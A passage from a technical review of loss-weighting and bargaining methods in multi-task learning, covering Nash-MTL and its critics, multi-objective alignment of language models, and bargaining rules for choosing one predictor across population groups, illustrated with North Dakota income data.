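Summing the losses requires one backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) per step, however many tasks there are. Nash-MTL requires one backward pass per task and then has to solve for the weights. On QM9, going through the training data once took 6.76 minutes with Nash-MTL, compared with 0.54 minutes when summing the losses. Three other methods that use every task's gradient took about as long as Nash-MTL, so the backward passes account for most of the increase.

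On MT10, Nash-MTL took 40.7 seconds per episode, compared with 7.3 for the ordinary shared model. PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that conflicts with another task, took only 9.7 seconds. It also needs all ten gradients, so the solver probably accounted for most of Nash-MTL's extra time.

Computing the weights only occasionally and reusing them in between makes training faster, because the steps in between need only one backward pass on an ordinary weighted sum of the losses. On MT10, updating the weights every 100 steps cut the time to 7.9 seconds but lowered the success rate to 87%. Updating them every 50 steps took 8.6 seconds and gave a success rate of 85%. The standard errors are two to three percentage points, so the drops in success rate could be partly due to chance. On QM9, updating every 50 steps made training almost ten times as fast but somewhat reduced accuracy.

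Another shortcut, which many methods use to save time, is to take gradients with respect to the network's shared features instead of its parameters. This made Nash-MTL train about six times as fast on QM9 but raised its average drop from 62.0% to 179.2%, slightly worse than the plain sum. The bargaining equation depends on the inner products between gradients, and inner products at the feature level generally approximate those at the parameter level poorly.

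### The defence of the plain sum

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) argued in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that researchers had been comparing their methods with a badly trained baseline, the plain sum of the losses. When they trained with the plain sum, they used the standard protections against overfitting: a penalty on large parameters, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and stopping early. For the robot tasks, they also stored more past experience and changed how they normalized the rewards.

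They compared the sum with MGDA, IMTL, PCGrad, GradDrop and random loss weighting. GradDrop randomly discards gradient entries whose signs disagree across tasks, and random loss weighting draws new task weights at every step. They did not test Nash-MTL, which came out as they were finishing their paper. The benchmarks were pairs of overlapping handwritten digits, 40 attributes of celebrity faces (CelebA), Cityscapes, MT10, and a version of MT10 with 50 tasks.

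No method consistently beat the plain sum. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the sum on CelebA. On the 50 robot tasks it took more than a week, and the sum took 15 hours. In Navon and colleagues' table for MT10, PCGrad scored 72% and the baseline scored 49%. Kurin and colleagues found that a well-stabilized sum did about as well as PCGrad on MT10, which casts doubt on that baseline.

They argue that specialized methods work partly by preventing overfitting. When they removed the protections against overfitting on CelebA, the plain sum and most of the other methods still drove every task's training loss close to its minimum, so conflict between tasks was not stopping the sum from learning them. The sum did begin to overfit sooner. They connect this to where the methods can stop. MGDA, for example, can stop at any Pareto stationary point, including points where the total loss could still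 fall, which resembles early stopping.

Kurin and colleagues extend the argument to Nash-MTL because its convergence theorem allows the same stopping points. The extension is weak in practice, since Nash-MTL's updates have a constant length and the parameters keep moving if the learning rate is fixed. Ban and Ji's results on CelebA offer better support. The average drop was 4.15% for the plain sum and 2.84% for Nash-MTL, but only 1.46% for random loss weighting, which isn't designed to resolve gradient conflicts.

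On Cityscapes, Kurin and colleagues picked the best point in training separately for each metric, so the scores for different tasks could come from different versions of the model. This removes part of the trade-off that a bargaining rule is supposed to manage. Kurin and colleagues also acknowledge that the plain sum may do worse in some settings.

### Retests that include Nash-MTL

In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) looked for such settings. They tuned the plain sum and 15 specialized methods, including Nash-MTL, and then made the problems gradually harder.

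When the two tasks were alike, such as classifying two overlapping digits, the specialized methods did no better than the plain sum. Their weights stayed close to one half, so they were nearly equivalent to the sum. When the model had to classify one of the overlapping digits and reconstruct an image of the other, the average drop was 9.0% for the sum and 3.1% for Nash-MTL.

On Cityscapes, Gama and Grassi started from Kurin and colleagues' two-task set-up and again found no clear difference between summing the losses and IMTL, the one method they followed through every stage. A gap opened when they added a third task, and it widened when they raised the number of classes from 7 to 19. In the hardest version, the sum was 5.3% worse than separate models, while the best specialized method was 0.6% better.

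The largest gap was on QM9, where the drop was 135.7% for the tuned sum and 53.6% for Nash-MTL, the best of the methods tested. Regularization did not significantly improve the sum on this dataset, so overfitting can't explain the difference.

Gama and Grassi attribute the pattern to interference between tasks, which they measure by the average cosine between each task's gradient and the mean gradient. It was about 0.7 on the easy two-task problems, 0.45 on the harder versions of Cityscapes and 0.3 on QM9. But this measure falls as the number of tasks rises, even without any conflict. For K perpendicular gradients of equal length it is 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.30 for QM9's 11. QM9's value is therefore about what it would be if its tasks, on average, neither helped nor hindered one another.

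Another of their experiments suggests that Nash-MTL's gain on QM9 comes from its final weights. Xin and colleagues (2022) had argued that a sum with well-chosen fixed weights can match any specialized method. To test this without an enormous search for weights, Gama and Grassi recorded Nash-MTL's weights at the end of training, then trained a new model on a sum with those weights fixed. Its average drop was 53.66%, compared with 53.62% for Nash-MTL.

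So on QM9 the benefit came from finding good weights, and recomputing them for each new conflict added almost nothing. This fits the view of Nash's rule as a weighted sum whose weights come from the problem. However, Gama and Grassi had to run Nash-MTL to get the weights. The result was also sensitive to the learning rate, since weights from a run with a different one gave drops of about 50% to 95%.

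The main difficulty for supporters of weighted sums is now finding good weights with little compute. *AutoScale* (2025) accepts that weighted sums often match or beat specialized methods, and proposes a way to choose the weights within a single training run. Gama and Grassi consider this search unnecessary because newer methods such as FAMO adapt the weights using only the loss values, without computing a separate gradient for each loss. FAMO's performance drop on QM9 was 56.9%, close to Nash-MTL's.

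Recent comparisons don't rank the methods consistently. In *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025), Nash-MTL has the best average rank on one benchmark, but the paper's own method has the smallest average drop in performance. Results also depend on the optimizer. *MAdam* (2026) modifies Adam for training with several objectives, which reduced the average error of Nash-MTL and two other recent methods on SARCOS, a seven-task robot-arm dataset.

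### FairGrad: from the sum to max-min

Ban and Ji treat the choice between the sum, Nash and max-min as a setting to tune. Their method, FairGrad, borrows a formula that engineers use to share capacity among the users of a communication network. With gᵢᵀd as task i's progress along the update d, FairGrad maximizes

Σ (gᵢᵀd)^(1−a) / (1−a), with a ≥ 0.

At a = 0 the formula is the total progress, as in the plain sum. As a approaches 1, it becomes equivalent to Nash's sum of logarithms, and as a goes to infinity it approaches the max-min rule. At a = 2, maximizing it minimizes the sum of 1/(gᵢᵀd), which is the total time the tasks would need to make one unit of progress each.

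By the same reasoning as for Nash-MTL, task i gets a weight of 1/(gᵢᵀd)^a, so a larger a shifts more weight to tasks that are progressing slowly. In the earlier example with gradients (1, 0) and (−6, 8), a step of length one lowers the two losses by 0.45 and 4.47 under Nash's rule, by 0.64 and 2.29 at a = 2, and by 0.75 each under max-min.

Only a = 1 is scale invariant. Multiplying a loss by c multiplies its term in the objective by c^(1−a), which changes the task's importance unless a = 1. At a = 2, multiplying a loss by ten cuts its task's importance to a tenth. Developers who choose a = 2 again rely on the units of the losses, although large losses now count for less instead of more.

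Even so, a = 2 gave the lowest average drop of the four values that Ban and Ji compared.

| Value of a | NYUv2 | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Nash) | −2.79% | 6.73% |
| 2 | −4.96% | 3.90% |
| 5 | −3.03% | 6.87% |
| 10 (close to max-min) | −1.00% | 10.54% |

In Ban and Ji's main comparison, FairGrad's average drop was lower than Nash-MTL's on every supervised dataset: 57.9% against 62.0% on QM9, −4.66% against −4.04% on NYUv2, 5.18% against 6.82% on Cityscapes, and 0.37% against 2.84% on CelebA. But they tuned FairGrad's parameter a in steps of 0.1, and Nash-MTL has no such parameter.

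Some of these differences are also smaller than the variation between implementations. At a = 1, FairGrad solves the same equation as Nash-MTL with different numerical software, yet its drop on NYUv2 was −2.79%, compared with −4.04% for Nash-MTL. This 1.25-point gap is twice FairGrad's advantage over Nash-MTL on the same dataset.

Ban and Ji also tried a change that needs much less computation. They replaced each loss with twice its square root and added up the results. This reduces differences in scale without removing them and still takes only one backward pass. It cut the plain sum's drop from 22.60% to 10.86% on Cityscapes, about three quarters of the way to Nash-MTL's result. On NYUv2, it cut the drop from 5.59% to 2.85%, less than a third of the way.

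### AuxiNash: unequal bargaining power

Nash's symmetry axiom treats all tasks alike, which doesn't suit a developer who cares about one task and adds others only to help the model learn it. Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2023), in *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game*, drop the axiom and give each task a bargaining power pᵢ, with the powers summing to 1. Their method, AuxiNash, maximizes

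Σ pᵢ log(gᵢᵀd),

and the equation for the weights becomes GᵀGα = p/α, dividing entry by entry. If the gradients are perpendicular, each task's progress relative to the length of its gradient is √pᵢ, so four times the power brings twice the progress. Rescaling a loss still doesn't affect the direction, because it only adds a constant to the objective.

AuxiNash learns the powers during training. After every 25 parameter updates, it estimates how a small change in each power would have affected the main task's loss on a separate batch of data, and adjusts the powers to reduce that loss. Computing this exactly would require inverting a very large matrix of second derivatives, so Shamsian and colleagues approximate it with a few extra backward passes. In a small regression problem with one helpful and one harmful auxiliary task, AuxiNash learned to ignore the harmful one.

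The separate batch comes from the training data. Shamsian and colleagues tried drawing it from a held-out tenth of the data instead, but the loss of training examples outweighed the benefit of an independent check. On NYUv2, the main segmentation score fell from 40.8 to 38.9, close to the 38.3 of a model trained on segmentation alone.

On NYUv2, AuxiNash had an average drop of −6.80%, compared with −4.76% for Nash-MTL. On a three-task version of Cityscapes, the figures were −5.15% and −3.23%. These comparisons favour AuxiNash because Shamsian and colleagues trained a separate AuxiNash model for each task, with that task as the main one, but only one Nash-MTL model for all three.

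The comparison is fairer when there is only one main task. Shamsian and colleagues trained an image classifier on 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, with two auxiliary tasks that need no labels, including predicting how far a picture has been rotated. Accuracy was 79.3% without the auxiliary tasks, 83.2% with the plain sum, 86.7% with Nash-MTL and 87.0% with AuxiNash. Most of the improvement over the sum came from bargaining with equal powers, as Nash-MTL does. AuxiNash gained another 0.3 points by learning the powers, which is within the variation between runs.

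## Gradient conflicts when language models are tuned on several objectives

Developers want a language model to do several things, such as answer correctly, be brief and avoid harm. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, found that training on several objectives together often improves some and worsens others, which they call cross-objective interference. In one experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, on mathematics problems with equal weights on accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Its accuracy on test problems rose from 2% to about 50% and then fell to 36%, while its average answer shrank from 989 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 113. When they rewarded only accuracy, the model ended at 54%, so most of the decline came from adding the other two objectives.

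Part of the pressure comes from the conciseness score. An answer counts as concise if it is shorter than the average length of all answers the model has produced so far in training, so the target gets stricter as the answers get shorter.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang explain interference with a covariance law. Suppose every answer to a prompt has a combined score s, and a small training step raises the expected score while a KL penalty keeps the model close to its current version. As with the optimal RLHF policy, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(ηs), where η is the step size. To first order, the expected reward on objective m changes by

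η × Cov(rₘ, s).

The covariance is positive if answers with a high combined score also tend to do well on objective m. If the covariance is negative, the step worsens performance on that objective.

For example, suppose a model gives four kinds of answer to a prompt:

| Answer | Probability | Accuracy | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Short and correct | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
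| Short and wrong | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Long and wrong | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The accuracy and conciseness rewards both average 0.5 and have a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is −0.15. If the combined score is the plain sum, each reward's covariance with it is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, so both improve. If conciseness has twice the weight, the covariance is 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 for accuracy and 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35 for conciseness. A step with η = 0.1 then lowers accuracy from 0.5 to 0.495 and raises conciseness to 0.535. Keeping the weights equal but adding a third objective that ranks these answers the same way as conciseness would lower accuracy by the same amount.

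The covariances here correspond to the inner products between gradients in Nash-MTL. Doubling the conciseness scores would halve their weight under Nash's rule, and both objectives would still improve. In theory, then, bargaining over each step should prevent this kind of interference.

The law matches some of the experiments. On IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, Lu and Jiang rewarded a model for following the instructions, for helpfulness and for conciseness. They measured helpfulness by the number of words, up to 150. When the three rewards had equal weights, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of the training prompts. Helpfulness fell by 0.04, while instruction following rose by 0.19.

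But the law doesn't explain why mathematical accuracy fell even though almost no training prompts had a negative covariance. Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the law covering only one small step. However, a long series of steps that each raised accuracy would still raise it overall, so the cause must be something the law leaves out. One possible cause is that updating a real model on one prompt also changes its answers to others, whereas the law treats each prompt separately.

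The objectives' gradients didn't conflict much either. The cosines between them were mostly zero or positive throughout training, so a method that resolves gradient conflicts would have little to fix.

### Nash-MTL on language models

Lu and Jiang compared nine existing rules. Five combine the rewards:

- fixed equal weights
- a dynamic weighting rule
- a Lagrangian method, which maximizes one objective subject to minimum levels for the others
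- a smoothed Tchebycheff rule, which concentrates on objectives far from their best values
- PAMA, which applies a version of MGDA's calculation to the rewards

The other four, MGDA, GradNorm, FAMO and Nash-MTL, come from multi-task learning and work with each objective's loss or gradient.

Interference depended more on the model than on the rule. In Lu and Jiang's main comparison on mathematics problems, which included their own remedy, 18 of the 20 runs on two Qwen2.5 models showed interference, compared with one of the ten runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than the noise, while another improved. They trained nine models in all, with up to 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones differed in the same way. Accuracy fell from 67% to 51% on Qwen2.5-7B-Base but rose from 31% to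 80% on Qwen3-8B-Base.

Their theoretical explanation is that training is more likely to stall if the model gives the best answer a low probability or if the gradients from different tokens cancel out. They could not use this theory to predict which models would have the problem, because some of its quantities take too much computation to calculate for modern language models.

This appears to be the first test of Nash-MTL on language-model alignment, and the results are not encouraging. On both Qwen2.5 models, Nash-MTL's accuracy fell at least 10 percentage points from its peak. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it improved all three objectives, but so did most of the other rules. The table gives average final IFEval scores, with standard deviations over three runs.

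| Rule | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.715 ± 0.032 | 0.693 ± 0.039 | 0.904 ± 0.027 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 ± 0.307 | 0.674 ± 0.072 | 0.961 ± 0.024 |
| MGDA (max-min) | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.541 ± 0.026 | 0.959 ± 0.019 |
| FAMO | 0.998 ± 0.002 | 0.485 ± 0.016 | 0.987 ± 0.010 |

Nash-MTL did slightly worse than equal weights on two objectives and better on the third. Its helpfulness score also varied about ten times as much from run to run as with equal weights, which is a bigger problem. This may be because Nash-MTL gives large weights to objectives with short gradients. An objective's gradient is short and mostly noise when nearly all of the sampled answers get the same score on it. Lu and Jiang capped the weights, but only at 1,000. They tried only one configuration, so a lower cap or Hu and colleagues' normalized version might be more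 stable.

Their remedy, COVER, tracks a moving average of each objective's covariance with the update and raises the objective's weight whenever that average is below a target. With the target for the accuracy objective set to 0.40, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base reached a final accuracy of 44%, compared with 36% for equal weights, but its conciseness score fell from 0.96 to 0.86.

However, the covariance never reached this target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until it made up 74% of the total. The gain may therefore come from steadily favouring accuracy rather than from reacting to the covariance. With a target of 0.15, which is within the covariance's usual range, final accuracy was 35%, no better than with equal weights. COVER also works too slowly to stop a sudden collapse. In a summarization task, the score for covering the content of a reference summary fell from about 0.24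 to 0.05 with or without COVER.

### Correcting the weighted sum

Lu and Jiang used reinforcement learning, but gradient methods also apply to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the optimal RLHF policy to get r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, where β is the earlier τ, and substitutes this into the Bradley-Terry formula. If annotators preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

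L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]).

When each objective has its own preference data, it also has its own DPO loss and gradient. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines these gradients using RACO, a modified version of the multi-task method conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad).

In the weighted form that Chen and colleagues use, CAGrad starts from g₀ = Σ wᵢgᵢ, where the developer chooses the weights wᵢ. It considers every update within a distance c‖g₀‖ of g₀, with c below 1, and selects the one with the largest minimum improvement across the objectives. CAGrad is therefore a max-min bargain, but only over updates close to the weighted sum. The solution is

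d = g₀ + c‖g₀‖ × G/‖G‖, where G = Σ pᵢgᵢ.

The correction weights pᵢ sum to 1 and favour objectives that g₀ does little to improve. Chen and colleagues found that the correction can be unstable in language models, whose gradients are noisy, and that it often shifted the update too far toward the objective the developer cared less about. RACO limits this shift by replacing each pᵢ with the smaller of pᵢ and the developer's weight wᵢ. Suppose the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction weights are 0.3 and 0.7. The clipped correction weights are 0.3 and 0.2, so the second objective's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%.

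The formula divides by the length of G, so the correction keeps its full length. Clipping therefore has no effect in the most extreme case, where the correction weights are 0 and 1. It changes them to 0 and 0.2, but G still points in the same direction.

After clipping, the update no longer maximizes the smallest improvement, so RACO is not a bargaining solution, although it is still designed to find steps that help every objective. Chen and colleagues prove that it converges to points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Ordinary training on the weighted sum can stop at any of these points too, so RACO may change which point training reaches but doesn't make new ones available. The result also depends on the units of the losses, as it does for any weighted sum.

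For their first experiment, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The objectives were quality and conciseness, and the better summary was longer in 60% of the pairs. They compared RACO with a weighted sum of the DPO losses and with AMoPO, which adjusts the objectives' weights during training. When quality had 80% of the weight, all three methods made the Llama model better at preferring high-quality summaries, but only RACO also made it better at preferring short ones.

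To test RACO on helpfulness and harmlessness, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with about 4 billion parameters on the BeaverTails safety data and used GPT-5.1 to judge the answers. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, RACO won 53% to 77% of the comparisons, depending on the model and the competing method. With less weight on helpfulness, it won only 46% to 49% on the instruction-tuned Gemma model. Chen and colleagues point out that the judge was instructed to put harmlessness first, while RACO traded a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness. The reported percentages are all close to multiples of 1/166, which suggests each is based on fewer than 200 prompts. Win rates within a few points of 50% could easily be due to chance.

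### Weighting objectives by their distance from convergence

The max-min rule can also stall when one objective is nearly finished. MGDA finds the weighted average of the gradients with the smallest length, so it puts most of the weight on short gradients, including those of objectives that have little left to gain. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, divide each gradient by its loss before computing the weights:

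minimize ‖Σ cᵢgᵢ/Lᵢ‖, with cᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ cᵢ = 1.

The method then updates the model along Σ cᵢgᵢ, using the original gradients. If the minimum loss is close to zero, Lᵢ/‖gᵢ‖ roughly estimates how far objective i is from its minimum. MGDA-Decoupled gives more weight to objectives that are further from their minimums.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues compared three methods on two losses that share a minimum, one much steeper than the other. MGDA-Decoupled came within 0.01 of the minimum in 265 steps. The plain average took 1,201 steps, and ordinary MGDA got stuck.

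Calculating the weights solves a max-min bargaining problem. Each objective's gain is the proportional fall in its loss, because gᵢ/Lᵢ is the gradient of log Lᵢ. The weights produce the bargained step only when they multiply the divided gradients gᵢ/Lᵢ. Applying them to the original gradients gᵢ removes the guarantee that no objective gets worse.

The gradients (1, 0) and (−6, 8) from the earlier example show how this can fail. If their losses are 1 and 10, dividing by the losses gives two gradients of length one, so both weights are ½. The update is then proportional to the sum of the original gradients, (−5, 8), which raises the first loss. So although MGDA-Decoupled shares the aim of finding a step that raises none of the losses, it is not a bargaining solution.

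This failure is less likely with DPO, because the losses have the same formula and usually stay closer together. They all start at log 2, or about 0.69, since the model is initially identical to the reference model. At the first step, MGDA-Decoupled is the same as ordinary MGDA. Vári-Kakas and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on comparable losses.

Tests of MGDA-Decoupled used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with answers rated for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the best-rated answers in the dataset. The net win rate is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. MGDA-Decoupled raised the overall net win rate by 2.3 points on Gemma-2-2b-it and by 4.7 points on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, more than any other method tested.

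MGDA-Decoupled had a small advantage over the plain average. Gemma's net win rates on the four separate objectives were 0.3 to 0.7 points higher, but the significance tests compare each method with the untrained starting model, not with the plain average. Vári-Kakas and colleagues suggest that larger gains are likely when objectives conflict more than these four, some of which are closely related. They left ordinary MGDA out of the language-model experiments, so the results don't show whether dividing by the losses helped.

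### Letting one objective lose temporarily

RACO and MGDA-Decoupled both look for steps that suit every objective. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that this can trap a model in a poor compromise, when a better one for everybody lies beyond a region where some objective has to get worse. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), uses reinforcement learning with a separate reward model for each objective. For each token, it estimates every objective's advantage Aₖ, which is how much better or worse than expected the token is for that objective. It then adds up the other objectives' advantages to get a surplus:

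Sₖ = Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼAⱼ/‖w₋ₖ‖,

where ‖w₋ₖ‖ is the length of the vector of the other objectives' weights. If objective k loses from the token but the surplus isn't negative, PLC multiplies the loss by 2σ(−Sₖ/τ), a number between 0 and 1. The model trains on the weighted sum of the advantages after this adjustment. A larger surplus means that the loss counts for less, and the temperature τ controls how quickly it fades.

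The size of a negative advantage doesn't affect whether PLC ignores it. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each have a weight of 0.5, and a token has an advantage of 1 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness. The weighted sum is −1, so ordinary training would make the token less likely. With τ = 0.05, PLC multiplies the harmlessness term by almost zero, which raises the sum to about 0.5, so training makes the token more likely.

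Tan and colleagues describe PLC as a negotiation in a cooperative game, but it isn't one of the standard bargaining solutions. Those solutions never leave a party below the disagreement point, whereas PLC lets a coalition override an objection. PLC also allows steps that aren't acceptable to every objective, in the hope that all of them benefit in the end.

Their theory doesn't establish that this happens. Tan and colleagues call a stationary point a trap if making one objective worse could still improve the others a lot, but this is also true of many good compromises. For example, if the two objectives are −(x − 1)² and −(x + 1)², moving in either direction from x = 0 helps one and hurts the other, so x = 0 would count as a trap even though it is Pareto optimal. Their convergence proof also assumes that PLC's departures from the ordinary weighted sum fade as training settles, and they acknowledge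 that leniency could stay active for a long time in practice.

The experimental results are better than the theory suggests. Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on BeaverTails, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge. On the Anthropic data, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness with PLC, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 with GAPO, a version of MGDA that scales all the gradients to the same length. Removing the leniency, which leaves something close to a plain weighted sum, lowered the rewards.

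But PLC is sensitive to its temperature, τ. In a test with humour and helpfulness, raising τ from 0.01 to 0.05 barely changed the total reward, but humour rose from 0.97 to 1.69 and helpfulness fell from 1.71 to 0.83. The surplus is measured in the same units as the rewards, so doubling every reward has the same effect on leniency as halving τ. Tan and colleagues did not compare PLC with Nash-MTL, and the RACO and MGDA-Decoupled papers do not include a comparison with it either, so Lu and Jiang's runs appear to be the only direct evidence on how Nash-MTL performs in language-model alignment.

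## Population groups bargaining over one predictor

Bargaining can also be used to choose among finished models, with groups of people as the parties. A lender or hospital often applies one predictor to everyone, although the best predictor for one group may work badly for another. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) treats the choice of a shared predictor as a bargaining problem.

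A group's risk, R_g(f), is the average loss of predictor f on the members of group g, and the group's utility is −R_g(f). The disagreement point is the risk under a baseline predictor f₀, which typically makes the same guess for everyone, such as the average income. The group's ideal is the risk under f_g*, the best predictor for that group alone. Han and colleagues define relative improvement as

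ρ_g(f) = (R_g(f₀) − R_g(f)) / (R_g(f₀) − R_g(f_g*)).

The denominator is the group's gap, the most that any allowed predictor could lower the group's risk. A predictor with ρ_g = 0.57 achieves 57% of that reduction, and a negative value means the group would do better with the baseline. The rule is to choose the predictor with the largest minimum ρ_g across groups.

### Why this is (almost) the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

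With two groups, moving along the Pareto optimal predictors from group 1's favourite to group 2's lowers ρ₁ from 1 and raises ρ₂ to 1. Both change continuously, so they are equal at some predictor along the way. Every other predictor gives at least one group no more than this one does, so this predictor achieves both the largest minimum fraction and the largest equal fraction, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule requires.

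The absence of jumps depends on convexity. Nash's bargainers achieve convexity by choosing between outcomes at random, but a developer can average two predictors instead. If the loss is convex, each group's risk under the averaged predictor is no higher than the average of its risks under the two original predictors, so choosing between them at random has no advantage.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky axioms are Nash's with independence of irrelevant alternatives replaced by monotonicity. Monotonicity means that if more outcomes become available and each party's ideal stays the same, nobody ends up worse off. *Bargaining Solutions* (Demuynck, 2026) gives a short proof that only one rule for two parties satisfies these axioms. The proof first rescales utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0), the ideals are (1, 1) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome is (x, x). The kite with corners (0, 0), (1,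 0), (x, x) and (0, 1) is symmetric, so its solution must be (x, x). The full set contains the kite and has the same ideals, so by monotonicity each party must get at least x. Because (x, x) is Pareto optimal, it is the only outcome that gives both parties at least x.

Han and colleagues say that their criterion is exactly the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but they define the ideal point differently. The standard definition, used by Kıbrıs (2008) in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, counts only outcomes that leave everybody at or above the disagreement point. Han and colleagues use each group's favourite predictor even if it leaves another group worse off than the baseline. When it does, one corner of the kite cannot be reached, and the proof no longer applies.

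### Worst-group loss and regret as bargaining rules

Three existing criteria fit the same framework. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the largest group risk, which is the max-min rule applied to utilities measured from zero. Another method maximizes the smallest reduction in group risk from the baseline, which is the egalitarian rule. Minimax regret minimizes the largest regret, R_g(f) − R_g(f_g*), and corresponds to the equal-loss rule.

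A small regression problem shows how much they can differ. Suppose a single feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, the baseline predicts zero, and the shared model multiplies the feature by a slope θ. The best slope is 1 for group A and 4 for group B. Under squared error, each group's risk is the squared distance from θ to its best slope, plus noise that no model can remove. The gaps are therefore 1 for group A and 16 for group B.

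| Rule | Slope θ | Group A's relative improvement | Group B's relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest minimum gain (egalitarian) | 1.00 | 100% | 44% |
| Nash | 1.29 | 92% | 54% |
| Largest minimum relative improvement | 1.60 | 64% | 64% |
| Minimax regret | 2.50 | −125% | 86% |

The egalitarian rule favours the group with the smaller gap, and minimax regret favours the group with the larger one. (With the standard definition of the ideal, the Kalai-Smorodinsky slope would be 1.45, because group B could not count on a slope above 2, where group A falls below the baseline.)

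Group DRO isn't in the table because its answer depends on the noise. The worst risk is lowest at θ = 1 if group A's noise variance exceeds group B's by 9 or more, and at θ = 4 if B's exceeds A's by that much. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proves that this dependence on noise can lead Group DRO to choose a predictor with higher worst-case regret. Its example has two candidate predictors and two populations, one without noise and one with a noise level of 0.25. Group DRO selects the predictor whose worst regret is 0.21, although the other's is 0.03.

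Unavoidable noise adds a constant to a group's risk. Subtracting the baseline or ideal risk cancels this constant, so gains and regrets are shift invariant, unlike raw losses. None of the three criteria is scale invariant, because each compares the groups' numbers directly. Multiplying group A's loss by 16 moves the minimax-regret slope in the example from 2.5 to 1.6, the slope that relative improvement selects without rescaling. Dividing each group's gain by the gap between its baseline and ideal risks puts both groups on a scale from 0 (baseline) to 1 (ideal), where maximizing the smallest gain and minimizing the largest regret are equivalent.

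Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, uses this to argue for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Suppose an arbitrator wants a rule that is scale invariant and gives each party at least the smaller of its payoffs under the egalitarian and equal-loss rules. With two parties, only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution meets both requirements.

### Incomes in North Dakota

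Han and colleagues' main example predicts the logarithm of income from age for full-time workers in North Dakota, using the 2018 American Community Survey. The achievable improvement for non-white workers is about ten times that for white workers. Minimax regret gives white workers −74% of their achievable improvement and non-white workers 82%. Maximizing the minimum relative improvement gives each group 57%.

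Minimax regret produces such a lopsided result because it equalizes the two groups' regrets. White workers fall short of their ideal by 174% of a small gap, and non-white workers by 18% of a gap ten times as large, so the two shortfalls are about equal.

Whether 57% each is fairer depends on whether errors are comparable across groups. Here both groups' errors have the same units, unlike the losses of two unrelated tasks. If the white workers' gap is 1 unit, switching from minimax regret to relative improvement lowers their risk by about 1.3 units and raises non-white workers' risk by about 2.5. Someone who thinks a given reduction in error is worth the same to everybody could reasonably object to the switch. But minimax regret leaves white workers with a model that is worse than guessing the average.

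The wider study covers 400 configurations, combining 50 states, two ways of dividing workers (by sex or by race), and four features used one at a time. For each configuration, Han and colleagues divided one group's gap by the other's. The ratios run from 0.04 to 3.48, and 26% of them fall outside the range 0.5 to 2. The table gives the percentage of states outside that range.

| Feature | Men and women | White and non-white workers |
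|---|---|---|
| Age | 2% | 34% |
| Education | 4% | 12% |
| Marital status | 14% | 50% |
| Householder status | 6% | 86% |

Large differences are therefore common between racial groups and rare between men and women. This is probably partly because the baseline predicts the average income of the whole sample, which is close to the majority's average but may be far from a minority's. A group's own model corrects the average as well as using the feature, so the minority's gap includes the error from predicting the wrong average. Han and colleagues interpret the ratio in North Dakota as age being ten times more predictive for non-white workers, but some of the difference may come from this error rather than from age.

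The 400 ratios show how often the groups' gaps differ, but they don't measure how often minimax regret does harm. Han and colleagues examine the rules' outcomes mainly in six configurations from California, Hawaii and North Dakota, which they chose because the gaps were very unequal. Minimax regret favoured the group with the larger gap in all six. When the model predicted income from education in North Dakota, women got 58% of their achievable improvement and men got −28%. When it predicted income from age in Hawaii, white workers got 78% and non-white workers got 24%.

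Using all four features together narrowed most of the gaps. In California, the ratio between men and women fell from 1.90 with marital status alone to 1.22. In North Dakota, the ratio between white and non-white workers rose from 0.10 with age alone to 0.32, still a threefold difference. Han and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it's hard to tell how much of the variation between states is due to chance.

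### What each rule satisfies

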